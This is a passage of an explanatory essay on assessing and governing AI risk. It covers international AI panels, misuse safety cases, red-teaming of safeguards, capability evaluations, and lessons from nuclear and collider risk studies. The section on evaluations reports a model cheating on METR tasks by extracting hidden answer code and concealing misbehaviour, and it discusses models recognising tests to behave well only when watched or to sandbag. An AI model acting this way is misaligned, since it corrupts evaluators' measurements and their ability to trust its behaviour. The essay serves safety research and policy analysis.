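| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An AI panel could use the same method. It could state with very high confidence that people use AI to make fake intimate images of others, because the evidence is robust and hardly anyone disputes it. The evidence that humans will lose control of AI this century is limited and agreement is low, so the panel would give that claim low confidence and no likelihood term. The panel could still include the claim, since the guidance allows low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if the panel explains why it included them.

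### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles, but governments have much less control over its text than over the text of IPCC reports.

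The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair, Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording. He and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and he decides if they fail. Panel members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, an option the rules do not give the writers.

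According to the UK government (2025), the team followed these rules for the first full edition. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the advisory panel provided only technical feedback. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also saw a draft, and the writers used their comments where they thought appropriate. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

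Much therefore depends on whom the Chair appoints. Bengio has warned publicly of catastrophe, but the writing group for 2026 included Sayash Kapoor and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, the two critics of extinction estimates from the previous section. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are both far more worried, were advisers too. The report carries a disclaimer that its text may not reflect the views of any individual contributor, so their names do not amount to endorsements.

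The principles require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* summarises the interim version's key findings, including that "Experts have different views on the risk of humanity losing control over AI" and that different experts think slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress is possible. An official learns from this that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. For the 2026 edition, the team drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to add more specific scenarios and forecasts.

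The team also found that a yearly report could not keep up with AI development. Writing for the January 2025 edition ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. In October and November 2025 the team published two short "Key Updates" between the annual editions, one on capabilities and their implications for risk, the other on technical safeguards and risk management.

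### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* without a vote. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs as needed, and its remit excludes military AI. According to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, by the civil society project CADE, the panel is also to update member states up to twice a year.

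Six months later, the General Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the intergovernmental dialogue attached to it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian state institutions. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Two of the members are still American, because members serve in a personal capacity. The panel cannot require companies to give it information, and opposition from the government with the most influence over them will not make access easier.

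The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". The same mistake appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, an earlier report by the UN AI Advisory Body, so the panel seems to have taken the wording from there. The Advisory Body also called its agreement a "majority consensus", which at least made clear that there might be a minority.

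When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it. The July report contains no such procedure and records no dissent from any member.

It does record disagreement among outside experts, and does so well on economics. The panel writes that "Macroeconomic forecasts span an order of magnitude". Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others project that national output will be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same pace of AI progress, so better measurements of AI's abilities are unlikely to settle it.

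The panel has found it harder to follow the ban on prescribing policy. It says "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. It also calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option". Both may be good ideas, but they are close to recommendations, and the second would give the UN, which created the panel, a larger role.

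Bengio holds posts in both AI bodies. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, which makes the two bodies even less independent of each other. The UN panel cites that report for several of its claims, including its account of the evidence dilemma.

### What consensus wording can hide

People who write by consensus tend to focus on what they can agree on. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism of the IPCC, whose authors agree most easily on quantified expected outcomes and may therefore play down extreme ones.

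The IPCC's sea-level projections are a well-known example. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the published research offered no sound basis for estimating it. The report stated this, but people who quoted only the range left out the caveat. In 2021 the IPCC again gave a likely range, but added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, which someone planning a sea wall needs to know as well as the likely range.

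The problem may be worse for AI because, as Bommasani points out, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% and one who puts it at 20% could both sign that sentence. It hides both positions by making the first member seem more worried than they are and the second less. The panel doesn't use scales like the IPCC's, which would at least have forced the members to discuss what "may" meant.

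Consensus is more useful when the claim is specific. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. People with very different views of AGI can check this claim, and if they all accept it, a government has good reason to rely on it.

A panel could publish how many members agree with each of its vaguer and more contested findings, and let the others explain in a paragraph why they don't. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something similar before the UN panel existed. Under this proposal, the report could include notes of dissent, and an advisory council would approve it by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The council could also amend the wording by the same majority to win political support, but this risks letting a coalition of governments vote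 a finding out.

Publishing dissent has drawbacks too. Members may be less frank if their governments can see how they voted, though reporting the vote count without names would reduce this problem. A lobby can also quote one dissenter as proof that "scientists disagree", as opponents of climate policy did for years. This is harder to avoid, but a reader who knows that 37 of 40 members accepted a finding is better informed than one who has only the phrase "broad consensus".

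### Reports that go out of date

The 2026 Safety Report appeared in February, and an official who relied on it to know how well AI can hack would have been out of date within two months. By April, according to the UN panel, preview models from frontier developers were finding previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. On a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best scores had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

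Faster publication leaves less time for checking. The UN panel took about three months and describes the result as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which means much of the scrutiny is still to come. Small errors got through. For example, the executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives the earlier year as 1940. This error is harmless, but a similar one could do harm if a regulator used the figure as a threshold.

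Some findings stay accurate for much longer. The interim report's 2024 description of experts' disagreement over the pace of progress was still fair two years later. A panel could therefore use its long reports for matters that change slowly, such as what the main disputes are and which evidence bears on them, and put test scores in short, dated updates with a warning to check for newer ones.

### No shared theory

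Climate scientists share a theory even when they disagree. They know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they can run their models on past decades and check the results against the record. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. But throughout those decades scientists knew which quantity they were arguing about, and governments could plan for both ends of the range.

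AI research has no such quantity for the risk of catastrophe. In Field's survey, people who saw AI as a tool and people who saw it as an agent had no shared model they could use to debate a number. If a panel used the IPCC's vocabulary without comparable physics to support it, readers could mistake its guesses for measurements. A panel could still write conditional findings, such as what would follow if systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown, and list the observations each side would accept as evidence.

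Bommasani, who is also in the Safety Report's writing group, thinks the field can do better. He distinguishes summarising evidence, which the Safety Report does, from building a consensus. When he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he believed nobody was building a consensus for AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which over 16,000 people attended in 2024, to take this on. He suggests starting with cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and a debate at the conference with surveys of researchers before and after.

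He expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided, since some predict that AI will replace all human labour by 2027 and others regard it as an important but normal technology. He first replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only through sustained effort. This is his weakest argument, because climate scientists had a common theory, which AI research lacks. He also argues that people with opposed views can agree on needs, such as better measurement, and on procedures for reducing uncertainty. For example, the 2025 Safety Report found a high-level consensus that the risks of releasing models openly should be judged by how much they add to existing risks, although experts still disagreed about how much they add.

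These replies suit the questions Bommasani would start with. One question is which tests of a model are valid and what they cost. European law requires certain developers to evaluate models by "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed on what those are. Another question is whether to use training-compute thresholds. Some researchers favour them, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Agreement on these questions would help legislators even if the same researchers still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

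NeurIPS has a conflict of interest, however. AI companies fund much of its work, and their employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leading positions. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts in peer review. But a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while a consensus on which models to regulate would affect all the large employers in the field at once. Publishing the survey results separately for industry and university researchers would show whether the two groups differed.

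## How can a risk with no track record be assessed?

A company about to release an AI model needs to estimate the harm it could do, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate this. Engineers had the same difficulty with the first nuclear power stations. They divided the accident they feared into steps, estimated how likely each step was from tests or experience with similar parts, and combined the results. Assessments of AI models follow the same method. They also share its main weakness, which is that nobody can be sure they have thought of every way things could go wrong.

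### One assessment from start to finish

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an assessment for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The same method suits the case from the first section, in which companies could not rule out that their models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The numbers below are hypothetical and only show how the parts of the assessment fit together.

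The developer starts with threat modelling, which means describing who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who keeps trying for more than two weeks. Specialists estimate how many people will try each year, how long they will persist and how much damage one success would do. Suppose they expect ten attempts a year, half lasting one month and half lasting six, and £1 billion of damage from each success. These figures are almost entirely judgement, as is the decision to model a novice, since a trained scientist might get a different kind of help from the same assistant.

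Next, the developer lists the abilities that would help someone on this route, such as explaining why an experiment failed, and tests the model for them in a capability evaluation. The developer tests a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Specialists then have to estimate a novice's chance of success from the test scores, and they have no established formula for this.

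*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts to translate AI benchmark scores into estimates of losses from cyberattacks. Its nine risk models split attacks into steps. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to find the spread of possible losses. This method makes the judgements behind the results visible, but the results still depend on them.

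The developer then measures how well its safeguards work, such as training the model to refuse, automatic filters on requests and answers, and account bans. It hires a "red team", people paid to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that to the red team's time. Someone has to judge whether the requests resemble those of real attackers and whether the testers are at least as capable as those attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers with proven skill, high pay for each success and no shares in the company. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than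 the testers.

In this scheme, safeguards work by using up an attacker's time. Someone who spends four months out of six getting past filters gets only as far as an unhindered user would in two. The chances of success might then look like this:

| | One-month attempt | Six-month attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 3% |
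| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% |

The expected damage is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the damage per success. Without the assistant, this is 10 × 0.0055 × £1 billion = £55 million a year. It rises to £300 million with an unprotected assistant and £110 million with a protected one. Even the protected assistant therefore adds £110 million − £55 million = £55 million a year in expected damage, which the developer compares with a limit it set in advance.

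Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. An expert who expected 20 attempts instead of ten would double the result. Their completed argument uses expert judgement as evidence in seven places. Choosing the most pessimistic value at every step would avoid false comfort, but they warn it would also produce false alarms.

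The assessment continues after release, because outsiders keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a trick that gets the model to answer any question. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. A one-month response would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

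### What capability tests can measure

UK AISI tests how well models find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. It rates each task by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought the length of cyber tasks AI could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing about 5.9-fold. A government that had planned its cyber defences around the first estimate would therefore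 have underestimated the task length by about a factor of two within a year.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out. The size of the latest jump is less certain because the test has few tasks hard enough to measure it. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has also timed human experts on only some of the tasks (over a third) and relies on estimates for the rest.

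The test makes the models look weaker than they are because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI uses the limit so that it can compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length. In separate simulations, attacks were easier than they would be in practice, because the company networks were small and undefended and the model started with access to them. Mythos Preview completed an attack on one network in six of ten attempts and on the other in three of ten.

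METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on its tests. As the AI news site Transformer explains in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

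When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

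Which figure to use depends partly on what one wants to know. Copying an answer doesn't show whether a model could do the task itself. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication.

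METR had no usable measurement when it reached its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did have one for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the reasoning was simpler. METR named two dangers, that the model might automate AI research or that it might copy itself and escape human control. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model posed little risk because it was a small step along the existing trend.

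### When a model recognises a test

Cheating often leaves evidence in the model's work. Testers have more trouble detecting a model that recognises a test and either follows the rules only while watched or does badly on purpose to hide an ability.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can often recognise the test. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one fails nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But suppose a dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves well whenever it does, and otherwise fails as often as before. It will then pass 91% of the time, so a pass lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

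A model that demonstrates a dangerous ability in a test clearly has it, so that result remains informative. Results that show no dangerous ability become less informative, and a developer needs those to justify a release.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and learned from OpenAI that the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model had a much cleaner record, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This view is sensible, but it means a clean record can't by itself show that a model is safe. The developer also has to monitor the model in real use and read the reasoning it writes down before it acts. METR adds that OpenAI should continue not to penalise the model for what it writes there, because penalties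 could teach it to hide its intentions.

Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example relies on the claim that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer that used the same argument now would need new evidence for that claim.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Even if a test captures all of a model's knowledge, the model may not help a beginner much. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers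 used a harmless virus and turned off the models' safety filters.

The main measure was success in the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. With so few successes, this is weak evidence either way. Based on these data, people with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without it to 2.6 times as likely.

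An optimist would emphasise that nearly everyone failed, even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, and the models had no filters. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect of those models on ordinary beginners is therefore unlikely.

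A pessimist would point out that the trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5% of the others. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. They had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a determined attacker with a newer model might do better.

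UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, supports the pessimist on one point. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports its finding that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. This doesn't contradict the trial, which measured laboratory work rather than written plans.

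Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is good evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about other people or later models. In the earlier hypothetical example, an unprotected assistant would add about £23 million of expected damage a year if it multiplied the unaided chance of success by 1.42, and about £89 million if it multiplied that chance by 2.62, the upper end of the range. A developer with a limit of £50 million could not tell from this trial whether its assistant exceeded the limit.

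### Safety cases and how reviewers attack them

A developer still has to show that all this evidence supports releasing the system. One way is to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted them.

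A safety case starts with a claim, such as "with its safeguards, this assistant adds less than £100 million of expected damage a year". The argument links this claim to smaller claims that would together imply it. In this example, they might be that the assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards keep this help small, and that the developer will maintain those safeguards. Evidence supports each smaller claim, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including test results, comparisons with other systems, records from real use and explanations of how a model produces its behaviour.

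The argument depends on what the model can do. If tests show that it lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can make an "inability" case without relying on safeguards. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, as in Clymer and colleagues' example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

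Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt some part of the case. They may dispute the evidence, for example because the red team was less skilled than real attackers. They may accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. For example, if one tester takes 40 hours to find a way past the filters, later users may need far less time because the first can publish the method. Or they may find a route to harm that the case left out. Feakins and colleagues identify another weakness in a published template for cyber risk. The template gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument for why that evidence should be enough.

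*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how confidence in a safety case depends on confidence in its components. Its example is a small part of a safety case, made up of seven components that must all hold. Being 95% confident in the whole part requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, the whole part has only a 48% chance of being sound. A full safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the case fails if any one of them does, so a second, separate argument for the same claim would help. The paper also recommends reviewers from outside the company, who are more likely to notice what the developer has missed.

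Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. In their safety cases, AI researchers mostly argue that tests shortly before release found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case for AI should likewise start before training, with decisions about what the model will learn and how it will work. Otherwise it may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made. Clymer and colleagues include testing after release, which answers part of the criticism, but their example begins with a finished model.

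### The reactor study of 1975

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident in this way. America had about 50 commercial plants of the relevant kind, and none had accidentally released a significant amount of radioactivity. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. Beforehand, the official Stephen Hanauer had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

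Rasmussen's team traced chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. For example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. A meltdown would then happen once in 100,000 years. But this assumes that the two failures are unrelated. An earthquake could cause both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If earthquakes cause a tenth of the pipe breaks, and such an earthquake also disables the emergency cooling half the time, the chance that the cooling fails after a break is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%. Meltdowns would then be about six times as likely.

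The study put an individual's risk of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for road accidents. Its stated margin of error for accident probabilities was a factor of about five in either direction. Critics attacked the study, and the Commission appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated margins of error were, in general, "greatly understated". The study had too little data for many components and dealt poorly with common-cause failures. It also gave no credit to operators who might improvise their way out of trouble, which would make its estimates too high. The reviewers added that nobody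 can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. The calculations were hard to follow, and the summary, which most readers relied on, did not emphasise the uncertainty enough. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document on the review, the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms.

The electricity industry's research institute disagreed with the reviewers about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The Commission sided with the reviewers. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the Commission's statement that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

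Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more, though one of the seven doubted that it could show with high confidence that meltdowns were very unlikely. The study had found that small coolant leaks and human error accounted for much of the danger, and the reviewers complained that the Commission's research and rules did not reflect this. Six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open, coolant escaped and the operators misread what was happening. The study had been more useful for ranking dangers than for calculating the total risk, and the same may be true of AI assessments.

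### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nuclear engineers at least had data on pumps and valves, but physicists assessing particle colliders had to rely largely on theory. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might produce a particle that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars or the Moon. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

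Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. X can occur either with A true or with A false, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to the total:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second, times the probability of the first given the second. Therefore

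P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion, so that P(X|A) = 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Even a much smaller claim would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who analysed the safety of a later collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same doubts about the argument, the total would still be one in a million.

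A one in 1,000 chance of error is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as in a 1954 American nuclear test that released 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. Or someone may make an arithmetic mistake. The analysis for the New York collider had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give an overall chance of error of about 0.3%, far more than the risk it reported.

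The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, but nobody had known that the gap was harmless when the collider started.

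A flawed argument might also have overstated the danger, but a claimed risk of one in a billion could be too low by far more than it could be too high. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to think dropping it is more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and one should accept the report's figure, the best estimate in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

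Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva dealt with this problem better. They argued first that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail, and Ord and colleagues still wanted an estimate of what would happen if they did. The collider has since run for years without such a disaster, as one would expect whether the risk was one in a million or far smaller.

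The formula makes little difference to a forecaster who already puts the risk from AI at 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) stresses that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, unlike those for colliders. The formula matters much more for a developer that claims a very low risk. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of catastrophe from a model at one in a million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the case. If the chance is one in a thousand when the case is unsound, the total risk is about one in 20,000, or 50 times the claimed risk. Barrett and colleagues found 95% confidence hard to achieve for even seven components.

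Lowering the one-in-a-million figure further would barely affect that total. Adding a second, independent argument could reduce it a great deal, because if each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if both assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, one mistake could make both wrong, just as an earthquake could break the pipe and disable the emergency cooling. The developer can also reduce the harm if its argument is wrong, for example by keeping the weights unpublished so that it can withdraw the model quickly. The hardest part of the formula to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong. For AI, experts would probably disagree about it as widely as they do about the overall risk.

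## How can an institution decide without agreed probabilities?

Reviewers can study the same safety case and still disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous. The developer or regulator must decide what to do with the model despite that disagreement. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for this, only some of which need a probability. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same facts.

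### Three rules and one table

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is either harmless or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The developer can release it to everyone now, release it in stages (starting with a few vetted customers and monitoring their use), or hold it back. The losses below are hypothetical and in arbitrary units.

| | If harmless | If dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 |
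| Staged release | 10 | 100 |
| Hold back | 70 | 70 |

One rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its two possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 1,000*p* for releasing now, 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 10 + 90*p* for staged release, and 70 for holding back. Releasing now is best if 1,000*p* is less than 10 + 90*p*, which is true when *p* is below about 1.1%. Holding back is best if 70 is less than 10 + 90*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 67%. Staged release is best in between.

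Someone who puts the chance of danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore choose the same action, so they don't need to agree on the probability before deciding. A sceptic at 0.1% would still prefer immediate release, but would give up only about 9 units by accepting staged release. Someone at 20% would give up 172 units by accepting immediate release, so staged release is the easier compromise.

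A second rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 1,000, 100 and 70, so the developer holds the model back. It would do the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the loss from holding back were 99 units instead of 70, and few people would accept either result.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice one could have made knowing the truth. The lowest possible loss is 0 for a harmless model and 70 for a dangerous one.

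| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 930 | 930 |
| Staged release | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Hold back | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret. A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone adds the option of destroying the model. The loss would be 200 if the model is harmless but only 20 if it is dangerous, because nobody could then steal it. The lowest possible loss from a dangerous model falls to 20, so the maximum regret from staged release rises to 80, while that from holding back stays at 70. Holding back now has the smallest maximum regret. An official who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result.

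### When people dispute the losses

People also disagree about the losses, and changing one number can matter more than changing the probability.

| Change to the original table | Staged release has the lowest expected loss between | Smallest worst loss | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% and 67% | Hold back | Staged release |
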